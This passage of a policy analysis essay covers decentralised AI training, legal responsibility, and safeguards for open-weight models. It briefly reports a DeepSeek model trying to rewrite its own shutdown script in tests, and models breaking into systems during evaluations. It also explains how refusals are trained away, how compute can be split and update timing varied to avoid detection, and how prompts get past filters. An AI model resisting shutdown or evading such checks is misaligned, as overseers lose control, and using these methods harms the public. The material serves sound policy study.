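Long, who works on such a system, shares this concern. He calls it the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning. The model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold it. To stop it, the machines' owners would have to withdraw at about the same time and give up the income it earns them. A sufficiently capable model might also persuade new people to join.

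He nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from frontier AI. The data and training methods would be public, so outsiders could check them for problems. Members would decide on changes together, and nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards. Pooling resources would also weaken the race between companies and spread power more widely.

The argument from transparency is the least convincing. Long writes that public data and methods would remove all risk of poisoned models, but in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment the backdoor came from a participant, not from the data or the published method. In later work, Long and colleagues at Pluralis also concede that splitting a model prevents people from inspecting or disabling its weights. They propose that a range of stakeholders monitor the model's behaviour, but this would probably miss a backdoor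 whose trigger nobody knew.

The case for shared governance is stronger. If the split works, a lone criminal cannot remove the safeguards, as he can with an open-weight model. But a majority could vote to remove them, and Long accepts that members with more computing power would have more influence. Voting is also a poor way to handle an emergency. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to shut down a run in September 2026, even though it had only its own staff to consult. The argument about racing is more speculative, because a successful network might become another competitor.

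The critics' case also has limits. Nobody can switch off a published open-weight model either, since copies remain on private machines. A split model at least stops working if enough of its owners leave. Volunteer networks have also been slow. Long cites one that generated up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is usable for one person but not for a large service. Many machines in recent decentralised training runs were in commercial data centres, whose operators could disconnect them under a court order.

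The No-Off Problem therefore mainly concerns a future system that is stronger than the best open-weight models and has no coordinator. The critics have the better argument about such a system, because Long's proposed benefits do not depend on the model being impossible to stop.

His emergency remedy shows how difficult it would be to add a way to stop training later. If a run seemed dangerous, outsiders could join it and deliberately send bad updates until it failed. This would work only if the network's checks were weak, so making the network more resistant to sabotage would also make a dangerous run harder to stop this way.

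A safer approach is to build a stop mechanism into the software from the start. It could require fresh permission at short intervals from, say, three of five named trustees, and stop if the permission expired. Machine owners could edit their own software to ignore this, but a split model needs at least one working copy of every part, so a run would end if all the holders of even one part complied. In Pluralis-8B, only the company's machines held the first and last layers, which probably let it stop the run on its own. Keeping control of one essential part would make a network less decentralised but preserve most of the benefits of shared computing power.

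### Who is responsible when nobody owns the run?

In practice, a decentralised run usually has an identifiable organiser, so a regulator would know whom to contact. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis all wrote software, chose the model's design and announced the results.

Under the AI Act, a provider can be a person, a company or an "other body". According to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, when a consortium develops a model, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be. The Commission decides case by case. The partners in a federation should therefore name the coordinator in their agreement and give it the powers it needs to comply.

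California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, instead defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. An organiser who launched a run on other people's machines would seem to have initiated it. The organiser could argue that only the participants used the computing power, but that argument looks weak because companies that rent clusters also train on machines they do not own.

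The harder case is a network that anonymous programmers launch and members govern by voting. A court could treat the members as a group. In 2023, a federal court in California ruled that Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders, was an unincorporated association and could be liable as a "person" under commodities law. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the platform's website to shut down. But the case is a limited precedent, because Ooki DAO did not appear in court to defend itself and the ruling concerned a different statute. Even with a favourable ruling, a regulator might struggle to collect a fine from anonymous members around the world.

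If Covenant AI organised a training run above the EU threshold, it could be legally responsible for security in buildings it had never seen and did not control. The AI Act makes no exception for providers who chose an arrangement they cannot supervise. An open network that trained a model stronger than any downloadable one would therefore probably have to either start vetting its members, which would make it a federation, or rely on technical substitutes that are not yet good enough.

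### Splitting compute to stay below a threshold

The methods that make decentralised training possible could also help someone hide a large run. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud companies. Each company sees a job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25.

Splitting a training run across sites does not change the developer's legal duties, because the threshold applies to all the compute used to train the model, wherever the machines are. Later fine-tuning also counts, so spreading the work over time does not avoid the duties either. Splitting a run only makes it harder for authorities to discover that the duties apply.

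Kryś and colleagues discuss several ways to detect a decentralised training run. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and look for jobs that resemble AI training. They could also monitor how much data a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, since the separate parts of a run have to share updates. Chips might eventually include mechanisms that help report how people use them, but that work is at an early stage.

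The companies would have to share information about customers, which raises concerns about privacy and trade secrets. The signal is also becoming harder to detect. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could wait longer or vary the timing to disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this, but they think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

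Open decentralised projects are easier to detect than secret ones because they need to advertise for contributors, and many publish their progress. Lidin and colleagues could use the public blockchain to count the identities that contributed to Covenant-72B, and anyone can estimate the model's total training compute from its published size and number of training tokens. A regulator worried about hidden runs would probably learn more from the records of large cloud companies than from watching projects that recruit in public.

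## Which safeguards survive the release of weights?

The organisers of an open training network cannot supervise everyone who holds a copy of the model. Similarly, a developer that publishes its weights can never supervise everyone who downloads them. Most safeguards on a hosted model are programs and staff around the model, which are not included in the download. A downloaded copy has only the safeguards that come from what training put into the weights or kept out of them.

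### What the developer gives up

If a customer asks a hosted model to help break into a hospital's network, a filter may block the question before the model reads it, and another may block the answer. If both fail, a monitoring program may flag the conversation, and the developer can close the account. The developer can also retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone. None of this applies to a person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off.

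| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer can see requests | Developer sees nothing |
| Input and output filters | Developer keeps them on | Users can remove them |
| Account bans | Possible | No accounts to ban |
| Updates | Reach every customer | Users can keep the old version |
| Recall | Developer can withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |
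| Refusals learned in training | Remain, though clever prompts may get past them | Users can train them away |
| Dangerous knowledge kept out of training | Remains missing unless a user supplies it | Users can restore it with suitable data |

Two OpenAI releases show that developers lose the ability to recall a model when they release its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can make a model harder to find by taking its files off a website, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made.

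Some people use this freedom to cause harm. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of text models that users have retrained to disable safeguards.

### Why further training removes refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. In post-training, the developer rewards it for declining dangerous requests. This mainly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge largely intact. Anyone with the weights can continue training the model and reward it for complying. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the model has little to learn.

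Refusals can also weaken by accident. A company might train a downloaded model on its own harmless documents and find that the model now answers questions it used to refuse.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals in 21 open-weight models withstand nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most effective settings for each model. They counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

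### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker retraining the model, measures how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that less returns the next time. The developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks to keep it useful.

Independent testers have usually broken such defences with only a few hundred steps of hostile training, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. The inventors had often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands. The gap probably arises because inventors train their models to withstand the attacks they thought of, and attackers can use others.

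Hossain and colleagues tested a well-known defence called TAR. It somewhat reduced the harm from the worst attack, but the protected model scored about 18% on the knowledge test even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Careful tuning helped some defences against a much weaker attack, so the approach may have some value against people who make little effort, but developers should not currently rely on it when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish.

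### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. This differs from finding poisoned text, which an attacker tries to make look ordinary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the removal method on weapons-related biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

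Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list of specialised biological vocabulary. It passed documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small language model then checked whether each remaining document was really about a dangerous topic. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

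The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. It then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences.

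That is a large improvement over a weak starting point. The retraining used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training:

550 billion ÷ 0.305 billion ≈ 1,800

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could be the main obstacle. The public data set they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The filter is therefore a bigger barrier to a novice than to a government laboratory with its own experts and data.

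A filtered model can also use information it is given, and the filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another defence, which disrupts how a model processes a chosen topic, made it harder for models to use supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both this and retraining. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. It matters more if the model can search thousands of papers and connect what they contain.

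The team also tried teaching the model false biology, which did not help reliably. Filtering also does not seem to work for general tendencies such as abusive language. A model needs precise facts to give dangerous scientific advice, and those facts come from a small share of its training text. It can pick up rudeness almost anywhere, and may need examples of it to recognise what to avoid.

These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, and no one has shown that the results hold for frontier models. Maiwald and colleagues tested how the effect changes with size by removing virus proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins rather than text, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt performance on virus proteins more in larger models and left other performance mostly unchanged. Restoring the lost ability also became more expensive with size,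 but cost only about $80 for the largest model. Even if it cost a thousand times more for a frontier model, $80,000 would be small compared with the cost of training one.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists both data filters and lasting removal of knowledge as research problems.

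### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If users can remove safeguards, tests of the model as released may understate the danger. OpenAI addressed this by attacking gpt-oss before publishing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

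The team first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version with access to a web browser to do as well as possible in biology, and another to solve hacking exercises.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

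OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level even after the hostile training. In biology, the altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own tests. It was generally the strongest open model, though usually by a small margin. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. The version trained for hacking barely improved and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

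This study is a better guide to release than a count of refusals, because it measures what an attacker could obtain. But OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, and other attackers might have better data or methods. On the other hand, the comparison with rival open models probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same hostile training. Wallace and colleagues also warn that many releases could each add a small risk and together reach a dangerous level.

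The study's results contrast with those of *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the data on a subject seems to leave plenty to learn from, so a filter probably has to remove nearly all of that data.

### Why filtering works less well for hacking

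Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. A model can write software or summarise contracts without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily, but hacking draws on the same skills as programming. Suppose a program asks for a name and stores it in a space meant for 20 letters, without checking the length. To fix the fault, a programmer has to understand that a longer name could overwrite other data, and an attacker has to understand the same thing to exploit it. Removing hacking manuals from the training data takes away some techniques and vocabulary, but the model can still learn from ordinary code how to find faults. Removing the ordinary code too would make the model a poor programmer and of little help to people defending their systems.

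The Chinese start-up Moonshot tried the filter anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have achieved that while still extending what open models could do.

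The comparison covers the model as Moonshot trained it, so it does not show how quickly an attacker could restore the missing skill. That may be fairly easy, since so much general programming ability remains. A security company founder quoted in Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) still considers such filtering a good balance between cost and effect. That view is reasonable if the aim is to slow down less skilled attackers.

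Other Chinese companies took related steps, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba withheld the weights of the full version of its latest flagship Qwen model. Both moves followed a Chinese government proposal in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical systems.

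Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had taken a different approach in August. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release. Such warnings have a lasting benefit if the organisations repair the flaws, because retraining the model cannot undo the repairs. But two weeks is little time for an organisation that has to test each repair before installing it.

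### GLM-5.2 and the gap between open and closed models

In 2026, SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, compared Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

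An American government assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reported more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks, but it never refused in ten longer exercises that involved building working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and less often than other Chinese ones. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that state a bad intention, which a sensible attacker would leave out.

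Refusals still have some value in an open-weight model, because many people use it through a company's website or never alter it. They matter much less against a determined attacker, who can remove them. The risk from such an attacker depends more on how capable the model is than on what it refuses to do.

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models depends on what testers measure. In Raschka's general comparison, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal in hacking to a closed model from February.

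Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on a test of the ability to build attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed. It remained well below the best closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found the model substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than earlier open models.

AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The gap is four to seven months, so an organisation that updates its systems once a year would miss the opportunity.

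### Closed models' safeguards also fail

Safeguards can fail even when weights stay private. Users can get past refusals with carefully worded prompts, or split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. Filters make this harder but are unlikely to stop every attempt. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers have used these services to weaken safeguards while avoiding the provider's checks. The 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests also show that a closed model can cause harm without a malicious customer.

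Hosted and open-weight models differ mainly in what their developers can do after a safeguard fails. A company that hosts its model can block a newly discovered way around its safeguards for every customer and close the accounts of people who used it. The publisher of an open-weight model can only warn people and release a better version, which attackers need not install. The hosting company's advantage depends on it noticing the failure and acting, and outsiders have limited means of checking whether it does.

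### What the public gains from open weights

The clearest evidence that releasing weights has benefits comes from safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effects of the missing data. Hossain and colleagues could test tampering only because they had the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and the UK AI Security Institute uses open weights to study models' inner workings. Companies could give selected researchers similar access to closed models, but the companies would choose who received it and on what terms.

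Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where Z.ai could not monitor or adjust it. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests. But Z.ai had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming ability, and on a private test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. To measure the full abilities of closed models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help.

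Defenders also benefit from open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff could not deal with the attack using closed models and turned to open ones. A likely reason is that safeguards against hacking cannot easily distinguish analysing an attack from preparing one. The Linux Foundation supports open software and has joined an industry alliance for open AI, so it is not a neutral source, but its example is concrete. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, also found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

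Attackers benefit from the same abilities. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither this case nor the Hugging Face one shows whether open models help defenders or attackers more. The balance probably varies by organisation, since a large bank can use a new model to repair its systems much faster than a village clinic can.

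Open weights can help protect privacy because a hospital, for example, can analyse patients' records on its own machines without sending them to an AI company. The supplier also cannot change or withdraw the copy the hospital has tested. But the largest models need expensive servers, and a hospital that rents them has to trust another company with its data.

Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Opus cost about 45 times as much, although DeepSeek's pricing may explain part of the difference. Lower prices help start-ups and universities, but also criminals who want to try the same attack thousands of times.

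Most of these benefits do not require the latest model. A hospital summarising records may need only an open model from last year, which it can already download. Researchers studying new abilities need newer weights, and so do defenders facing attackers who use the newest closed models. The case for publishing a more capable model therefore depends on what it would add for users like these, not on the total value of existing open models.

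## Who decides whether frontier weights may be published?

In the EU and the United States, no law requires a developer to get a licence before publishing model weights. The developer decides, sometimes under rules it wrote itself. Governments can influence the decision, but they have few ways to correct it afterwards because copies stay in circulation.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, made its name with models that anyone can download. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* On 3 December, the company attached conditions to that promise in its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights and has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

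The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation (such as mass deception) and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that in each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. The result determines what the company must do before it publishes the weights.

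| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

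A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all precautions. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. It approves online services separately, so a model may be available on its website but not for download.

Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested in all four areas without the filters that protect the online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the online service would therefore have underestimated the problem.

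With the filters removed, the model still has the refusals it learned in training, which users can train away at little cost. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to comply with dangerous requests and then measured what it could do. Unless DeepSeek did something similar, its tests would show how its model behaves for an ordinary user, but not for a skilled attacker.

DeepSeek also measures a model's tendencies separately from its abilities. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because a user can retrain the model and change its tendencies.

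### A model that leads in only one area

Consider an imaginary DeepSeek model with the scores below. In the four risk areas, a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| | Best open-weight model | New model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 68 | 60 | 75 | Not used |
| Cyberattacks | 40 | 72 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological hazards | 50 | 45 | 65 | L1 |
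| Manipulation | 55 | 57 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 25 | 45 | L1 |

A rule based on general ability would treat this as a routine release, since people can already download a better model. Under DeepSeek's policy, the cyber score alone blocks publication unless the company can show a safety margin.

Suppose the red line is a model that can help an unskilled person disable a well-defended power grid. The testers switch off the model's filters and have it attack a simulated grid. If it fails early in every attempt, even with extra computing time and better tools, DeepSeek could reasonably claim a safety margin. If it fails only at the last step, a user with some experience might be able to complete the attack, and the company should not publish the weights.

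DeepSeek could then try to remove some of the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and test again. A cyber score of 60 would move the model to L2. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could offer the original version through its website if it received the separate approval for hosted services.

The levels can also change while the model stays the same. If a rival published weights that scored 74 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model, at 72, would fall from L3 to L1 in that area. Its L2 rating for manipulation would still require a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but the company would no longer have to show a safety margin for cyberattacks. The Code of Practice similarly exempts models from its security duties if a stronger one is available for download. DeepSeek compares models by risk area, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*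 (2026) points out, whereas the Code does not define the comparison.

DeepSeek will find it hard to measure the closed frontier because it can test rivals' closed models only through their public services, where refusals and filters may lower the scores. Lower scores would make DeepSeek's own model look closer to the frontier and more likely to reach L3, so this error should be on the side of caution.

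### How much the policy binds the company

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. The company also promises to keep the people who evaluate models independent of those who release them, which should help, although they all still work for DeepSeek.

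Outsiders will struggle to check the committee's decisions. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits. It promises that each release will come with a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but not the full analysis of the safety margin. Two honest committees could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same model, and the public would not know how close either decision was.

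The policy is still a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without publishing any evidence of safety tests. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to start testing before their models become dangerous. Few Chinese developers had published such tests. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese companies.

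### Other developers' rules

American developers wrote general rules earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) lists risk frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Meta's framework is the closest comparison because Meta wrote it while publishing the weights of its main models. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced the framework as a guide to release decisions. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation or loss of control. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta does not release it before reducing the risk. If a model would enable a catastrophe that is not possible with existing tools, Meta stops developing it.

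Meta's thresholds thus depend on what a model could help someone do, while DeepSeek's levels depend first on how the model compares with others. DeepSeek's levels are easier to apply because test scores are easier to obtain than evidence about catastrophes. Meta's approach is more stable because a rival's release does not change how much help a model gives. DeepSeek's red lines add a similar absolute limit, but only from L2 upwards.

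Other open-weight developers have acted case by case. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training data, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Alibaba withheld the full version of its latest flagship model. These decisions were at least as cautious as anything DeepSeek has yet done under its new policy. But one-off decisions give outsiders little basis for predicting the next one, whereas a written policy gives them grounds to complain if the company breaks it.

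Such complaints may be the only penalty. Liu questions whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in publishing, since open weights attract users who would otherwise have little reason to choose it over a better-known American company.

### How the EU's Code can delay or stop a release

Two measures in the Code of Practice bear directly on open release. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, marketing or using a systemic-risk model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks, reassess them, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that can withstand deliberate attack, including hostile fine-tuning, and that suit how the signatory plans to distribute the model.

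Together, the two measures can amount to a ban on open weights, though neither mentions one. For example, a model without safeguards might give novices dangerous help with biology. A company that hosts the model can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts, and might reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot count on any of those safeguards or on the model's refusals. If it has no other way to reduce the danger, Measure 4.2 bars it from publishing.

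More often, the measures would probably delay publication. Measure 5.1's examples include staged access, in which a developer initially limits access to trusted users and holds back the weights. They also include filtering the training data, which works better than refusals once the weights are published but has to happen before or during training. A developer that discovers the problem in the final tests might have to repeat months of work.

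The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. An open developer should need a wider margin than a closed one, because the owner of a hosted model can respond if attackers later discover a better way to use it, while the publisher of open weights has to allow for such discoveries at release.

A company that has signed the Code makes the initial decision by setting and applying its own standard for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question that judgement, and the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the AI Act. These powers also cover companies that have not signed the Code. The Act's preamble counts direct download as a way of putting a model on the market, so the Commission's powers extend, at least on paper, to a Chinese developer that offers its weights to Europeans.

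An order to withdraw an open-weight model could stop European companies from hosting it, but could not remove it from private computers. A developer might also avoid the EU market by excluding Europe in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds the model into its own product despite this exclusion can become the model's provider and take on the provider's duties. But that company could not undo the developer's failure to test the model before release.

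### What American law can reach

US federal policy currently places more controls on hosted models than on open ones. Executive Order 14409 provides for a federal review of advanced AI models, but reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, officials review models that a company could still withdraw after release, but not those that nobody can withdraw. The exclusion has some practical basis, since the strongest open-weight models come from China and a review of American models would not cover them. It also spares small developers and universities a burden that large companies can handle more easily. Neither reason applies well to a large American company about to publish a model stronger than any already available for download.

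In June 2026, the government also issued an export directive on models that Anthropic hosts. Export rules suit hosted models because the company can check who its customers are and cut off those in a forbidden country. It can also adjust access if the government changes the rules. Once weights are on a public website, the developer has no comparable customer list.

Publishing weights limits export controls in law as well as in practice, because American export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it left out published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model to a customer in some countries, but could have published the weights without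 one. The department announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

Export controls on secret technology preserve an advantage over a rival country, and publication ends that advantage regardless of the law. But export controls do little to stop publication. To prevent a dangerous release, the government needs a power that applies before the weights are uploaded.

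### Are weights speech?

A law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that block publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards.

The closest cases concern computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 but withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

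The government can sometimes restrict publication even when the First Amendment protects it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. Courts can uphold such a restriction if it serves a substantial public interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

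Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because nobody wrote the individual numbers or can read an argument in them. But researchers learn from weights and communicate by sharing them, and a model contains its developer's choices about what it should output. A paper that explains how to train the model would be much better protected than the weights.

Judges would probably look at how narrowly the government had drawn the rule. A ban on publishing one model, after tests showed it could help novices attack water systems, would have a fair chance of being upheld. A general duty to obtain approval for every large model, with no deadline for officials to decide and no right of appeal, would be much more likely to be struck down.

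### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the federal government a role in deciding whether frontier weights may be published, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when and how officials could intervene.

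Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights best, because release could be refused while the developer still had the only copies. It also raises the free-speech problem most directly.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. For open weights, the effect of a block would depend heavily on how quickly the regulator acted, since an order issued a week after the upload would mainly affect companies that host the model.

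The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems well before a release. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Liability is hard to apply to open weights. If a stranger retrains a model that then damages a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the original developer or the stranger caused the harm. Developers might stop publishing weights if they expected to pay for harm from every altered copy, but they would have little reason to be careful if they never had to pay. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas the strongest open-weight model changed within 100 days in the second half of 2026.

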